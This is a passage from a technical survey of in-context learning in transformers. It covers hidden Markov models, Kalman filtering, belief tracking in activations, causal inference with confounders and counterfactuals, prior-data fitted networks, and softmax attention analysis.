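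Deora and colleagues found the same behaviour in regression. Half of their prompts used a weight vector whose last $d/2$ entries were zero. Given at least $d/2$ but fewer than $d$ noiseless examples from such a rule, the restricted and full least-squares solutions both fit the examples perfectly, but the model's predictions were closer to those of the restricted solution. With more than $d/2$ examples, favouring the restricted solution is easy to justify, because labels from a full weight vector would almost never fit the restricted form by chance.

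Their test on GPT-4 is weaker evidence. The examples fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits", and GPT-4's answers followed the first rule. This may be because copying a bit is more familiar from its training data. Copying is also not a special case of the majority rule, whereas a first-order chain is a special case of a third-order one.

The model trained on orders one and three was also tested on orders absent from its training data. On fourth-order sequences, it used third-order counts. On second-order sequences, its predictions were almost equally close to second- and third-order counts, as expected, because the two agree on such data when prompts are long.

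Feder and Urbanke measured how much a transformer's loss rises when test sequences have a structure absent from training. They trained transformers on two-coordinate chains with a known code and 64 symbols, then randomly relabelled the symbols in the test sequences. After 1,024 tokens, the transformers' loss was 2.31 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the true chain. A Bayesian predictor still based on the original code had an excess loss of 2.30 bits, and in theory this excess never falls below about 2.24 bits, however long the prompt. When they instead trained four-layer models on a mix of three families of chains, the models came within about 0.005 bits of the Bayesian average over the families after four tokens.

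## Sequences driven by hidden states

In the sequences so far, everything that influences the next token is visible in the prompt, even if the model has to work out which positions matter. In a hidden Markov model (HMM), the Markov chain itself is invisible. A hidden state moves with transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s)$, and each state $s$ produces a visible token $o$ with emission probability $E(o\mid s)$. Many hidden paths can produce the same tokens, so a predictor can only hold a belief $b_t(s)$, the probability of each state given the tokens up to position $t$. Bayes' rule updates it with each new token:

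$$b_{t+1}(s')\;\propto\;E(o_{t+1}\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s)\,b_t(s).$$

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the chain stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. State A emits a 1 with probability 0.8, and state B emits a 1 with probability 0.2. If the current belief in A is 0.8, the probability of being in A at the next step is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. The next token is therefore a 1 with probability $0.74\times0.8+0.26\times0.2=0.644$. If a 1 appears, the belief in A rises to $0.592/0.644\approx0.92$.

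The belief contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future. In this example, old tokens quickly lose their influence, so a short window of recent tokens gives nearly the same predictions. The Even process, an example from *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025), shows that no fixed window is enough in general. It also has two hidden states, and the number of 1s between consecutive 0s is always even. After an even run of 1s, the next token is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After an odd run, it must be a 1. If the last ten tokens are all 1s, which happens one time in 32, a ten-token window cannot show whether the run is odd or even. The best prediction from the window gives 0 a probability of 1/3, but the correct probability is either 1/2 or 0. A longer window fails less often but still fails, whereas a running belief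 only has to track whether the run is odd or even.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues distinguish learning the hidden structure from inferring the current state. A transformer trained on a single hidden Markov model (HMM) can store the HMM's transition and emission probabilities in its weights and use the prompt only to track the state. If every prompt comes from a new HMM, the transformer must also estimate these probabilities from the prompt, without observing the hidden states.

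### Tracking the state of a known system

For linear dynamical systems with a hidden state, $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+w_t$ and $y_t=Cx_t+v_t$, the classical method is the Kalman filter. It corrects its estimate by a multiple of the last prediction error:

$$\hat x_t=A\hat x_{t-1}+L\,(y_{t-1}-C\hat x_{t-1}).$$

The matrix $L$, called the gain, depends on the system and the noise. With Gaussian noise, $\hat x_t$ is the mean of the belief.

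Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, construct a single softmax attention layer whose estimates stay within any chosen distance of the Kalman filter's at all times. Each token holds a past estimate and a past observation. The layer applies the Kalman formula to each pair $i$ to get a new estimate $\tilde x_i$, then averages these estimates with weights proportional to $\exp(-\beta\|\tilde x_i-\tilde x_t\|^2)$, where $\tilde x_t$ is the newest. Expanding the square gives products of pairs of entries, so attention can compute the weights if the tokens also contain those products. For large $\beta$, only estimates close to $\tilde x_t$ keep much weight, so the average is close to $\tilde x_t$. With a window of $H$ tokens, each step adds an error of at most $H/\sqrt{2e\beta}$. These errors don't build up because the filter shrinks old errors at a geometric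 rate.

The construction needs no positional encoding, and its MLP block does nothing. Attention to the past doesn't help either, because the layer is exactly the Kalman filter when $H=1$, and a larger $H$ only adds an error that has to be suppressed through $\beta$. The memory comes from feeding each estimate back in as an input, which makes the layer a recurrent network. The system's matrices are fixed in the weights. The theorem therefore shows that softmax is compatible with Kalman filtering, but not that an ordinary transformer can filter a sequence of raw observations in one pass.

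An ordinary transformer has to rebuild the belief from the tokens in a fixed number of layers. Hu, Liu and Jin (2024), in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, measured how much of a handicap this is. For each of several kinds of HMM, they trained transformers with one to seven layers and a single-layer recurrent network on five million sequences of 120 tokens from one fixed instance. The recurrent network learned every task at full length, and always at least as fast as the transformers. The transformers' results depended on how far back the relevant evidence reached:

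| Task | Transformer result |
|---|---|
| Randomly drawn HMMs and linear systems, where old tokens soon stop mattering | A fixed number of layers is enough |
| Cyclic HMMs, where every past token affects the state, with the true beliefs as training labels | The length learned grows roughly exponentially with depth |
| A cyclic HMM that only occasionally reveals its state, with next-token training | No model with up to seven layers learned even short sequences |

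The exponential growth comes from multiplying matrices in pairs. Each token corresponds to a matrix that updates the belief, and the belief after $T$ tokens depends on the product of all $T$ matrices. One layer can multiply neighbouring pairs, the next can multiply the results, and so on, so $L$ layers cover $2^L$ tokens. Hu and colleagues proved that this works with about $\log T$ bits of precision. They state the theorem for deterministic transitions and a known starting state, where the tokens aren't needed, but the proof covers the useful case in which each token selects a matrix. For random transitions their proof needs about $T$ bits, because the products become exponentially small. Rescaling the products at every layer would probably avoid that.

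Depth doesn't explain all the failures. Seven layers should be enough for 128 tokens, but on one task consisting only of such matrix products, the seven-layer model never handled more than 26. In the hardest task, the state is visible only at rare moments, so next-token training provides little information about it. Feeding the transformer's outputs back in every 8 tokens, which again makes it partly recurrent, let three- and four-layer models handle 60 tokens on two of the tasks but slowed training. This method could not help with the hardest task, where there are no beliefs to train on.

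### Beliefs inside trained transformers

When next-token training succeeds, the belief can often be read from the model's activations. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on an HMM with three states and three tokens. Each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can occur form a fractal pattern. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the final layer reproduced this pattern, even when they fitted the map to only 20% of the inputs. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so it was not just an artifact of fitting a map to high-dimensional data.

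Their other process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Some beliefs about its hidden state give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones, so it is useful to keep them apart. The model did so, although a linear map could recover the beliefs only from all layers together.

These processes had at most five hidden states. A successful readout also doesn't show that the model uses the belief. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, tested whether it does by changing the belief inside the model. Their sequences consist of shuffled triplets, each with a binary cause and two binary effects. Each effect matches the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context, and each context has its own tokens. At 0.8, one effect gives odds of 4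 to 1 for the matching cause, two agreeing effects give 16 to 1, and two conflicting effects cancel out. In one context, they never trained the model to predict the cause after both effects, so it had to transfer the rule from the other contexts.

The 45 trained models, each with about 4,000 parameters, mostly succeeded. Attention averages the two effects, so its output contains the direction of the evidence but not the amount. The final layer normalisation supplies the amount, because the vector is shorter after two effects than after one, and dividing by its scale amplifies the belief. In cases left out of training, the vector shrank too little, so the models were underconfident. When Mohammadpour and Franke shifted the belief by hand, the predictions for the cause and the remaining effect changed together, approximately as Bayes' rule requires.

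The evidence that the belief affects the model's predictions is therefore stronger here, but the task is easier than tracking an HMM. The cause appears as a token in every triplet, so it is hidden only until that token appears, and the match probabilities are stored in the weights. The data also could not establish that the cause is a cause, since other causal graphs would produce the same triplets.

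### Learning a new hidden process from the prompt

One way to handle a new system is to put its parameters in the prompt. In *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, Akram and Vikalo (2024) trained GPT-2-style transformers with a different linear system in each prompt. Given the transition matrix, the noise levels and past measurements, large models with enough context predicted almost exactly as the Kalman filter does. Small models and short contexts gave predictions closer to plain regression, which ignores how the state changes. Without the transition matrix, the predictions came close to those of the dual Kalman filter, which estimates the matrix and the state together. Akram and Vikalo also show that transformers can perform the filter's arithmetic, but they do not prove that training teaches them to do so.

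Hao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Multi-task Learners*, give a construction for HMMs in which the prompt contains $n$ short demonstration sequences of $L$ tokens from the same HMM, followed by a longer sequence to continue. The prompt doesn't include the HMM's parameters. The construction reduces the problem to regression on windows of $L-1$ tokens, so it doesn't have to track a belief about the hidden state.

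About $\log L$ lower layers copy earlier tokens into separate slots at each position, and each layer roughly doubles how far back the copying reaches. The window at each position is then a self-contained example, independent of where it stood in the prompt. Hao and colleagues call these decoupled features. Each of the $T$ upper layers performs one gradient descent step on the regression from windows to next tokens across the demonstrations. The model then applies the result to the latest window.

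This requires several assumptions:

- The hidden transitions have low rank $d$, so a few features of the current state determine the next one.
- Different beliefs lead to different token probabilities. If two beliefs differ by some amount, the resulting token distributions differ by at least $\gamma$ times that amount. Old tokens then lose their influence, and the average error from using a window is at most of order $d\,e^{-\gamma^4L}$.
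- The best prediction from a window is a linear function of its tokens.
- The windows in the demonstrations vary in every direction, so their covariance has a smallest eigenvalue of at least $\alpha>0$.

The remaining error shrinks exponentially in $T$ and like $1/\sqrt n$. A guarantee about average error can hold for the Even process because windows of all 1s are exponentially rare.

Linearity is the most restrictive assumption, and the two-state example violates it. There, seeing a 1 instead of a 0 as the next token raises the belief in A by 0.39 after two 1s, but by 0.59 after a 1 and a 0. The eigenvalue condition can never hold as stated for windows of two or more tokens. Each token is a one-hot vector, so the entries at each position sum to one, and the difference between the sums at any two positions is always zero. Using the smallest non-zero eigenvalue instead should repair the proof,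 since gradient descent from zero never moves in the redundant directions.

Hao and colleagues also trained a 16-layer transformer on a mixture of 8,192 HMMs with 128 hidden states and 16 tokens. Its accuracy improved with more demonstrations. Nearby tokens were easiest to read out from the lower layers, as in the construction. But the identity of the HMM also became readable in higher layers, so the model may have identified an HMM from the training mixture instead of estimating a new one.

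### Pretrained language models on synthetic HMMs

Language models can predict sequences from hidden Markov models (HMMs) without any training on HMMs. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 234 HMM settings, with 2 to 64 states and contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens. In most settings, the models' accuracy approached that of a benchmark that used the true parameters. In a representative comparison, Qwen2.5-7B improved faster and more steadily than the standard algorithm for fitting HMMs (Baum-Welch), predictions based on counts of short token sequences, and small networks trained on the same sequence.

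The benchmark that Dai and colleagues call optimal falls slightly short of it, because it uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the single most likely hidden path and then predicts as if the last state on that path were certain. In the two-state example with a belief of 0.8 in A, the benchmark gives a 1 a probability of 0.74, while the optimal predictor gives it 0.644. Both predictors would guess a 1, so their accuracy is the same here, but their guesses can differ in other cases. When the hidden chain changes quickly, a predictor that is given the parameters but uses only the latest token does nearly as well as the benchmark. High accuracy in those settings is therefore weak evidence that the language model tracks a belief about the hidden state.

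The models fell short of the benchmark in two conditions, even at 2,048 tokens. In the first, randomness was near its maximum, and the benchmark itself hardly beat chance. In the second, the hidden chain mixed slowly, meaning that its earlier states influenced later ones for a long time. The second failure is more informative because there was more to predict. Dai and colleagues point out that the benchmark also needed long contexts under slow mixing, up to 512 tokens in one case. Some gap is unavoidable because the benchmark is given the parameters, while the language model has to infer them.

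They conjecture that the models do something like spectral learning, which estimates an HMM from the frequencies of token pairs and triples. Their bound for spectral learning also gets worse when mixing is slow. However, the bound grows with the number of states, whereas the number of states did not affect how fast the language models converged once normalised entropy was held fixed. Even if the trends matched, that would be weak evidence that the models and spectral learning share an algorithm.

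Results on animal behaviour were mixed. With more than 1,000 trials in the prompt, a language model predicted the choices of seven mice with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for an HMM-based model designed by neuroscientists. For rats learning from changing rewards, longer prompts barely improved the language model's predictions, and a specialised model did much better.

### How the loss falls with context

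Tracking a state and learning parameters both improve predictions along the prompt, but at different rates. Riechers and colleagues start from the fact that the lowest possible log loss at position $\ell$ is the entropy of that token given all earlier ones. If the process is stationary, meaning its statistics don't depend on position, this entropy cannot rise with $\ell$. Any model that reaches the minimum, whatever its architecture, must therefore improve with context until there is nothing more to learn.

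For independent tokens from a known source there is no improvement, and for a known Markov chain of order $k$ it ends after $k$ tokens. For the Even process, the excess over the final loss halves every two tokens, because only a prompt consisting entirely of 1s leaves the state uncertain. Estimating an unknown parameter takes much longer. If each prompt consists of flips of a new coin with a uniformly drawn bias, the excess loss is about

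$$\frac{1}{2\ell}\text{ nats},$$

so halving it requires twice as many tokens. This is the same cost of $1/(2\ell)$ per free parameter that applies to transition matrices. After 20 tokens, the excess is about 0.0002 nats for the Even process and 0.025 for the coin. With only a few possible coins, the decay eventually becomes exponential again, since the model only has to identify one from a list. Small transformers trained on these processes closely followed the predicted curves.

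A slow, power-law decay doesn't prove that a model is estimating parameters, because nested structures such as matching brackets can also produce one. The improvement also holds only on average. For a model trained on coins of every bias, the expected loss on a fair coin rises from 0.69 to 0.75 nats after the first flip, because either outcome moves the prediction away from even odds.

The claim in the paper's title depends on defining in-context learning broadly, as any fall in loss as context grows. This definition includes tracking the state of a process stored in the weights. The claim also covers only prompts from the training distribution, and it assumes that training gets close to the minimum loss. Transformers did not get close to the minimum on Hu and colleagues' hardest task.

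## Confounding, interventions and counterfactuals in context

As the barometer example showed, a model can predict observations as well as possible and still be wrong about an intervention. A structural causal model makes the difference exact. It has one equation per variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term. For a treatment $x$ and an outcome $y$, the equations are

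$$x=f_x(u_x),\qquad y=f_y(x,u_y).$$

The noise terms stand for everything the model leaves out. If a hidden factor influences both of them, $x$ and $y$ are confounded. Three questions about such a model can have different answers:

- **Observation:** what is $y$ usually like among units that happen to have $x=a$? The equations run as they are.
- **Intervention:** what would $y$ be like if someone set $x$ to $a$? The equation for $x$ gives way to $x=a$, and the noise is still random.
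- **Counterfactual:** what would $y$ have been for this particular unit if $x$ had been $a$? The new equation for $x$ applies, but the noise has to be consistent with what happened to the unit.

Suppose half of all patients take a drug, and 80% of those who take it recover, compared with 20% of those who don't. At least three models fit these data. In the first, patients take the drug at random, 60% recover only with it, 20% recover either way and 20% never recover. In the second, they also take it at random, but 80% recover only with the drug and 20% only without it. In the third, the drug does nothing. Half of the patients are strong and always recover, the other half are weak and never recover, and 80% of the strong patients take the drug but only 20% of the weak ones do.

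| Model | Recovery among patients who took the drug | Recovery if everyone had to take it | Chance that a patient who took it and recovered would have recovered without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps or makes no difference | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| Helps most, harms the rest | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| No effect | 80% | 50% | 100% |

The first two models agree even about interventions, so a randomised trial could not tell them apart.

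A longer prompt does not help either. All three models give any set of records the same probability, so the records cannot change how plausible one model is relative to another. A Bayes-optimal predictor that starts with equal belief in the first and third models will put recovery under compulsory treatment at 65%, however many patients it has seen. In the whole population, 40% took the drug and recovered, 10% took it and did not recover, and the records do not show how the other half would have responded to it. Without further assumptions, the records therefore show only that recovery under compulsory treatment lies between 40% and 90%.

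A causal quantity is identifiable if all the models under consideration that produce the same observations also give that quantity the same value. Identifiability therefore depends on which models one is willing to rule out.

### Regression with a hidden common cause

The in-context regression problem of Garg and colleagues has no confounding, because the label noise is independent of the inputs. Liang, Balasubramanian and Lai (2024), in *Transformers Handle Endogeneity in In-Context Linear Regression*, add a hidden variable $u$ that affects both:

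$$x=\Theta^\top z+\Phi^\top u+\omega,\qquad y=\beta\cdot x+\phi\cdot u+\varepsilon.$$

The task is to find $\beta$, the effect of the inputs on the label. Take one-dimensional variables with $\beta=2$, all other coefficients equal to one, and $z$, $u$, $\omega$ and $\varepsilon$ independent with variance one. Least squares then gives a slope of $7/3$ however long the prompt is, because part of the relation between $x$ and $y$ comes from $u$.

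The variable $z$ can be used to find the right slope because it is an instrument, a variable that affects $x$ and is related to $y$ only through $x$. A lottery for places on a training course is a typical instrument for the effect of the course on earnings. In the example, raising $z$ by 1 raises $x$ by 1 and $y$ by 2 on average, and dividing the increase in $y$ by the increase in $x$ gives $\beta$.

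Two-stage least squares extends this to several inputs and instruments. It first regresses $x$ on $z$, then regresses $y$ on the predicted inputs $\hat x$, which contain only the variation that comes from the instruments. It needs at least as many instruments as inputs. The data can show whether an instrument affects the inputs, but they generally cannot confirm that it affects the label only through those inputs.

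Running one regression after the other would take many layers, since the second would have to wait for the first. Liang and colleagues let both proceed at once. With the examples as the rows of $Z$, $X$ and $Y$, each step computes

$$\Theta\leftarrow\Theta-\eta Z^\top(Z\Theta-X),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta-\alpha\,\Theta^\top Z^\top(Z\Theta\beta-Y),$$

where the update of $\beta$ uses the old $\Theta$. They proved that for small enough step sizes, $\beta$ converges exponentially fast to the two-stage estimate. In the example, using long-run averages instead of sums and starting from zero with both step sizes at 0.5, the first six values of $\Theta$ are 0.50, 0.75, 0.88, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.98. Those of $\beta$ are 0, 0.50, 1.11, 1.56, 1.81 and 1.93.

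Two attention layers without MLP blocks can perform one such step. Every token stores the current $\Theta$ and $\beta$ alongside its own data. The first layer computes the predicted input $\hat x_i=\Theta^\top z_i$ for every example, and the second uses these predictions to update $\Theta$ and $\beta$. The attention applies $\max(0,s)$ to each score $s$ instead of softmax. Its heads come in pairs, and each pair can reproduce a linear score because $\max(0,s)-\max(0,-s)=s$. The weights are the same at every step, so the model can run the two layers in a loop.

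That is a representation result. A further theorem concerns the weights that minimise the loss on $N$ training prompts. It bounds the difference between their expected loss on new prompts from the same distribution and that of a predictor given $\beta$. The bound has one term that shrinks exponentially with the number of loops, one that shrinks like $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, and one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. Weak instruments make the $1/n$ term much larger. The theorem leaves open whether gradient descent finds these weights.

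This result depends largely on the design of the training prompts. The hidden variable $u$ affects the $n$ examples but not the query, so the query's label is $\beta\cdot x$ plus independent noise. Training therefore rewards the interventional answer directly. If $u$ also affected the query, the best prediction in the example would be $2.5x-0.5z$ instead of $2x$, because the difference between $x$ and $z$ is evidence about $u$. A model with the same architecture and the same examples in the prompt would learn this second rule if it were trained to complete ordinary confounded records.

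In experiments with five inputs, ten instruments and up to 50 examples, a two-layer block looped ten times was nearly as accurate as two-stage least squares, and both were better than ordinary least squares. The transformer did better than two-stage least squares in three harder cases, but these results need careful interpretation. With weak instruments, or with three instruments for five inputs, the transformer can use what it learned in training about the likely values of $\beta$, which helps on test prompts from the training distribution but could mislead it on others. In the third case, the inputs depended on the squares of the instruments. A zero-mean Gaussian variable is uncorrelated with its square, so the linear first stage of two-stage least squares could not detect this relationship.

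### What would have happened to this example

Models can also train on simulated answers to counterfactual questions. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) uses prompts made of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i=\beta x_i+u_i$, where $\beta$ is new in every prompt and the noise $u_i$ is independent of the inputs. Each prompt ends with a hypothetical input $x'$ and the index of one earlier pair. The model has to output the label that this pair would have had if its input had been $x'$.

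Predicting a counterfactual label for an observed pair requires inferring the pair's noise. If $\beta=2$ and the pair is (3, 7), its noise is $7-6=1$, so the label for $x'=5$ would have been 11. For a new example with input 5, the best prediction would be 10. In general, the counterfactual label is $y+\beta(x'-x)$. The model copies the noise from $y$, so the only error comes from estimating $\beta$, and it shrinks to zero as the estimate approaches the true value.

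Their lemma extends this to any outcome of the form $y=T(f(x),u)$, provided that $f(x)$ and $y$ together determine $u$. The counterfactual outcome is then a function of observed values:

$$y'=T\big(f(x'),\,T^{-1}(f(x),y)\big),$$

where $T^{-1}$ recovers the noise.

| Outcome | Inferred noise | Counterfactual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x)+u$ | $y-f(x)$ | $y+f(x')-f(x)$ |
| $f(x)\,u$ | $y/f(x)$ | $y\,f(x')/f(x)$ |
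| $\exp(f(x)+u)$ | $\log y-f(x)$ | $y\exp(f(x')-f(x))$ |

The drug example does not satisfy the condition. A treated patient who recovers may be someone who always recovers or someone who recovers only with the drug, so the outcome does not reveal the noise.

The lemma also assumes that $T$ is known, but observations and interventions may not be enough to determine it. Suppose $y=2x+u$ in one model, while in another $y=2x+u$ for negative $x$ and $y=2x-u$ for positive $x$. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the two models agree on all observations and all interventions, and both satisfy the lemma. For a unit with $x=-1$ and $y=-1$, the noise is 1, and the label for $x'=1$ would have been 3 in the first model and 1 in the second. Miller and colleagues describe the transformer as estimating $T$ from the prompt, but no prompt contains the information needed to distinguish these two models.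 In their experiments the choice comes from pretraining, where the simulator supplies true counterfactual labels and each transformer is trained on a single family of functions.

A 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer learned the linear task almost perfectly. Three kinds of recurrent network also learned it but needed more examples. To find out which parts of the transformer matter, Miller and colleagues trained reduced versions. Models with only MLP blocks, which cannot use the rest of the prompt, did no better than always predicting the average. Attention-only models improved with longer prompts.

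They also split eight attention heads across one, two, four or eight layers. The error fell with depth, which makes sense because the model has to find the indexed pair, retrieve both of its numbers and combine them with an estimate of $\beta$. In the full transformer, each extra layer also added an MLP block, but depth also helped in the attention-only models.

More diverse pretraining lowered the error too. Diversity here is the exponential of the entropy of the task distribution, which equals the number of tasks when all are equally likely. The benefit also held when the test tasks came from a different distribution from the training tasks. The effect resembles the shift from memorising to estimating in models trained on lists of Markov chains.

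For sequences, Miller and colleagues used a noisy version of the Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe the numbers of predators and prey. The prompt contains one trajectory, observed at up to 25 random times, and new starting numbers. The model has to predict how the two populations would have developed from that start under the same random shocks. If $Y_t$ is the observed number of predators and $g_t$ the drift (the predictable part of its rate of change), the counterfactual number is

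$$Y'_t=Y_t+(Y'_0-Y_0)+\int_0^t(g'_s-g_s)\,ds.$$

The paper's own formula omits the difference in starting values, which would make the two trajectories start at the same point.

The error fell as the number of observed times rose from 15 to 25. A simple recurrent network had the lowest average error and the transformer the highest, but the error bars overlapped. These results are weaker evidence that the models infer noise than the regression results are, because a longer trajectory also helps a model estimate the equations' parameters, which would lower the error even if the model ignored the noise.

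### Transformers pretrained to estimate effects

A prior-data fitted network is a transformer that takes a whole dataset as its prompt and predicts the answer to a query about it. It is pretrained on data from a simulator, which acts as the prior over possible processes. *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) and *CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) use this method to estimate causal effects. Their datasets have independent rows, so the relevant dependence is between columns. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) addresses trajectories, which such models had not covered.

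For every training dataset, Do-PFN's simulator draws a causal model, generates ordinary records from it, then sets the treatment by intervention and generates new outcomes. The transformer is trained to predict the new outcomes from the records. A control model trained with the same simulator to predict ordinary outcomes was significantly worse at predicting the results of interventions. As in the regression problem, the training target determines what the model learns to predict.

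Robertson and colleagues proved that this training minimises the divergence between the true and predicted distributions of outcomes under intervention, averaged over simulated causal models, including some with hidden confounding. They point out that the theorem does not imply that the model can recover every effect. For example, if the simulator produced only the first and third drug models, equally often, the optimal prediction would be the 65% given earlier.

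CausalPFN's simulator excludes hidden confounding, generating only processes in which, among units with the same observed features, treatment is independent of how a unit would respond to each treatment, and every treatment has a positive probability. Balazadeh and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor's estimates converge to the true effects, for almost all processes drawn from the prior, if and only if the effects are identifiable within that prior. The proof groups all processes that produce the same observations. Enough data identify the right group, but the estimate is then correct only if every process in that group has the same effect.

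When the observations do not determine the answer to a causal question, the spread in the predictions never disappears. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) proves that with unlimited data, the prediction converges to the prior restricted to the causal models that fit the observations. *FADO* (2026) shows how much depends on the simulator's assumptions. When all relations are linear, observations can determine the direction of a causal arrow if the noise is non-Gaussian, but not if it is Gaussian. A network pretrained on linear models with non-Gaussian noise can learn to infer the direction.

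In *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025) criticise Do-PFN because its estimates may never converge to the true effect. They proved that a prior that gives any weight to models violating the identifying assumptions cannot guarantee convergence unless errors happen to cancel. Their own system, CausalFM, has a separate prior for each setting, such as one with an instrumental variable, and the user must use subject knowledge to choose the setting.

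The theorem is correct, but ruling out hidden confounding only moves the uncertainty into the user's choice of assumption. Given the drug records, a predictor that makes this assumption would assign ever more probability to an 80% recovery rate under compulsory treatment. If the drug does nothing, the correct rate is 50%, and the vaguer prediction of 65% is closer. Ruling out confounding is sensible when there are good grounds outside the data, such as a lottery that decided who got the treatment.

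All these guarantees also assume that the simulator covers the real process. Do-PFN's uncertainty was well calibrated in a test with a hidden confounder, but the test data came from the same kind of simulator as the training data. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that performance on real data depends on how well the simulated models capture real causal relations.

A simulator that covers the real process may not be enough to prevent bias. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, showed that estimates of the average effect can stay biased as the data grow, even without hidden confounders. The simulator may generate strong confounding through the observed features so rarely that the network in effect assumes there is hardly any. This bias is compatible with the convergence theorem for CausalPFN, which allows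 exceptions that have probability zero under the prior.

Their correction divides the error in each treated unit's predicted outcome by that unit's probability of treatment. For each untreated unit, it divides the error by the probability of no treatment and reverses the sign. It then adds the average of all these values to the estimated effect. They proved that under suitable conditions the corrected uncertainty approximately matches that of an efficient classical estimator in large samples.

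These models did well in their developers' first comparisons. CausalPFN had the best average rank across 310 standard estimation tasks, and Do-PFN was competitive with methods that were given the true causal graph. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*. They simulated 40 causal worlds and gave the estimators the same data, with the same true effects, but with different extra columns: the confounder itself, a variable through which the treatment acts, an instrument, or noisy measurements of the confounder.

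No pretrained causal model was best in all four cases. CausalFM had the lowest error in the case with an instrument. In the other three, the best method combined TabPFN, a network pretrained only for prediction, with an explicit formula for the causal effect. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CausalPFN and Do-PFN, which received the instrument as an ordinary feature with no indication of its role. But the best TabPFN method also had the lowest error on ACIC 2016, a benchmark where all confounders are observed. Its mean squared error was 1.1, against 3.2 for CausalPFN, 23.6 for CausalFM and 31.5 for Do-PFN.

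Jung and colleagues then changed the simulated worlds in two ways. When they reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome, CausalPFN's estimates changed considerably, even though the true treatment effect stayed the same. When they doubled the true effect, Do-PFN's estimates followed the change poorly.

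## From linear attention to softmax attention and MLP blocks

The exact error curves for in-context regression, with either independent or correlated inputs, all assume linear attention. Practical transformers use softmax attention followed by MLP blocks, and both make the curves much harder to calculate.

### Why linear attention allows exact averages

For a noiseless linear rule, the one-layer prediction is

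$$\hat y=w^\top S\,\Gamma x,$$

where $S$ is the prompt's average of $x_ix_i^\top$. The prediction is linear in the trainable matrix $\Gamma$ and polynomial in the data. The average loss is therefore quadratic in $\Gamma$, and its coefficients are averages of products of data entries. For Gaussian data, Wick's theorem gives these averages. It pairs up the factors of a product in every possible way, multiplies the covariances of the pairs, and adds up the results. If the inputs are independent with identity covariance, it gives

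$$\mathbb E[S^2]=\Big(1+\frac{d+1}{n}\Big)I.$$

The best $\Gamma$ is the inverse of this matrix, which is the isotropic, noiseless case of the preconditioner that Ahn and colleagues found.

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, used the same properties to track pretraining on a fixed set of prompts. Because the prediction is linear in the weights, training with infinitely small gradient steps follows a linear differential equation with an explicit solution. With $d=10$, 100 examples per prompt, and 10 pretraining prompts, the training loss fell almost to zero while the test loss rose. With 100 pretraining prompts, the test loss fell throughout training. Their analysis assumes independent Gaussian inputs.

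In softmax attention, the trainable weights are inside exponentials, so the loss is no longer quadratic in them. The prediction is also a ratio, with every example appearing in the denominator. The average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages, so Wick's theorem cannot be applied term by term. Adding a nonlinear MLP block after linear attention causes a different problem, because the calculation then involves the average of a nonlinear function of a polynomial in the data.

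### Softmax attention on Gaussian tokens

For Gaussian tokens and a very long prompt, the softmax ratio has a simple limit. Let the tokens $z$ be independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. A token's score is $u\cdot z$, where $u=Uq$ depends linearly on the query $q$. As the prompt grows, the softmax average of the tokens tends to

$$\frac{\mathbb E[z\,e^{u\cdot z}]}{\mathbb E[e^{u\cdot z}]}.$$

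This is the mean of $z$ under a new density, proportional to the old one times $e^{u\cdot z}$. Completing the square in the exponent gives

$$-\tfrac12z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z+u\cdot z=-\tfrac12(z-\Sigma u)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\Sigma u)+\text{constant}.$$

The exponential weights keep the density Gaussian with the same covariance and shift its mean to $\Sigma u$, which is linear in the query. With a value matrix $V$, the output is $V\Sigma Uq$, the same as for linear attention on an infinite prompt. If the tokens have mean $m$, the output gains a constant term $Vm$.

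In regression with Gaussian inputs, each token $(x_i,y_i)$ is Gaussian once the task $w$ is fixed. The prediction tends to $w^\top\Lambda\Gamma x$, where $\Lambda$ is the input covariance, so $\Gamma=\Lambda^{-1}$ again gives the right answer.

The equivalence fails for non-Gaussian tokens, even in an infinite prompt. Suppose a prompt endlessly repeats the inputs (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and labels each input $x$ with $w^\top x$, where $w=(1,3)$. For the query (1, 1), linear attention with the inverse covariance predicts the true label, 4, while softmax attention with the same weights predicts 3.21. For the query (3, 3), the true label is 12, but softmax attention predicts only 4.80, because a weighted average of labels cannot exceed the largest label in the prompt, which is 5. An infinite prompt of Gaussian inputs has no such limit because it contains arbitrarily large labels.

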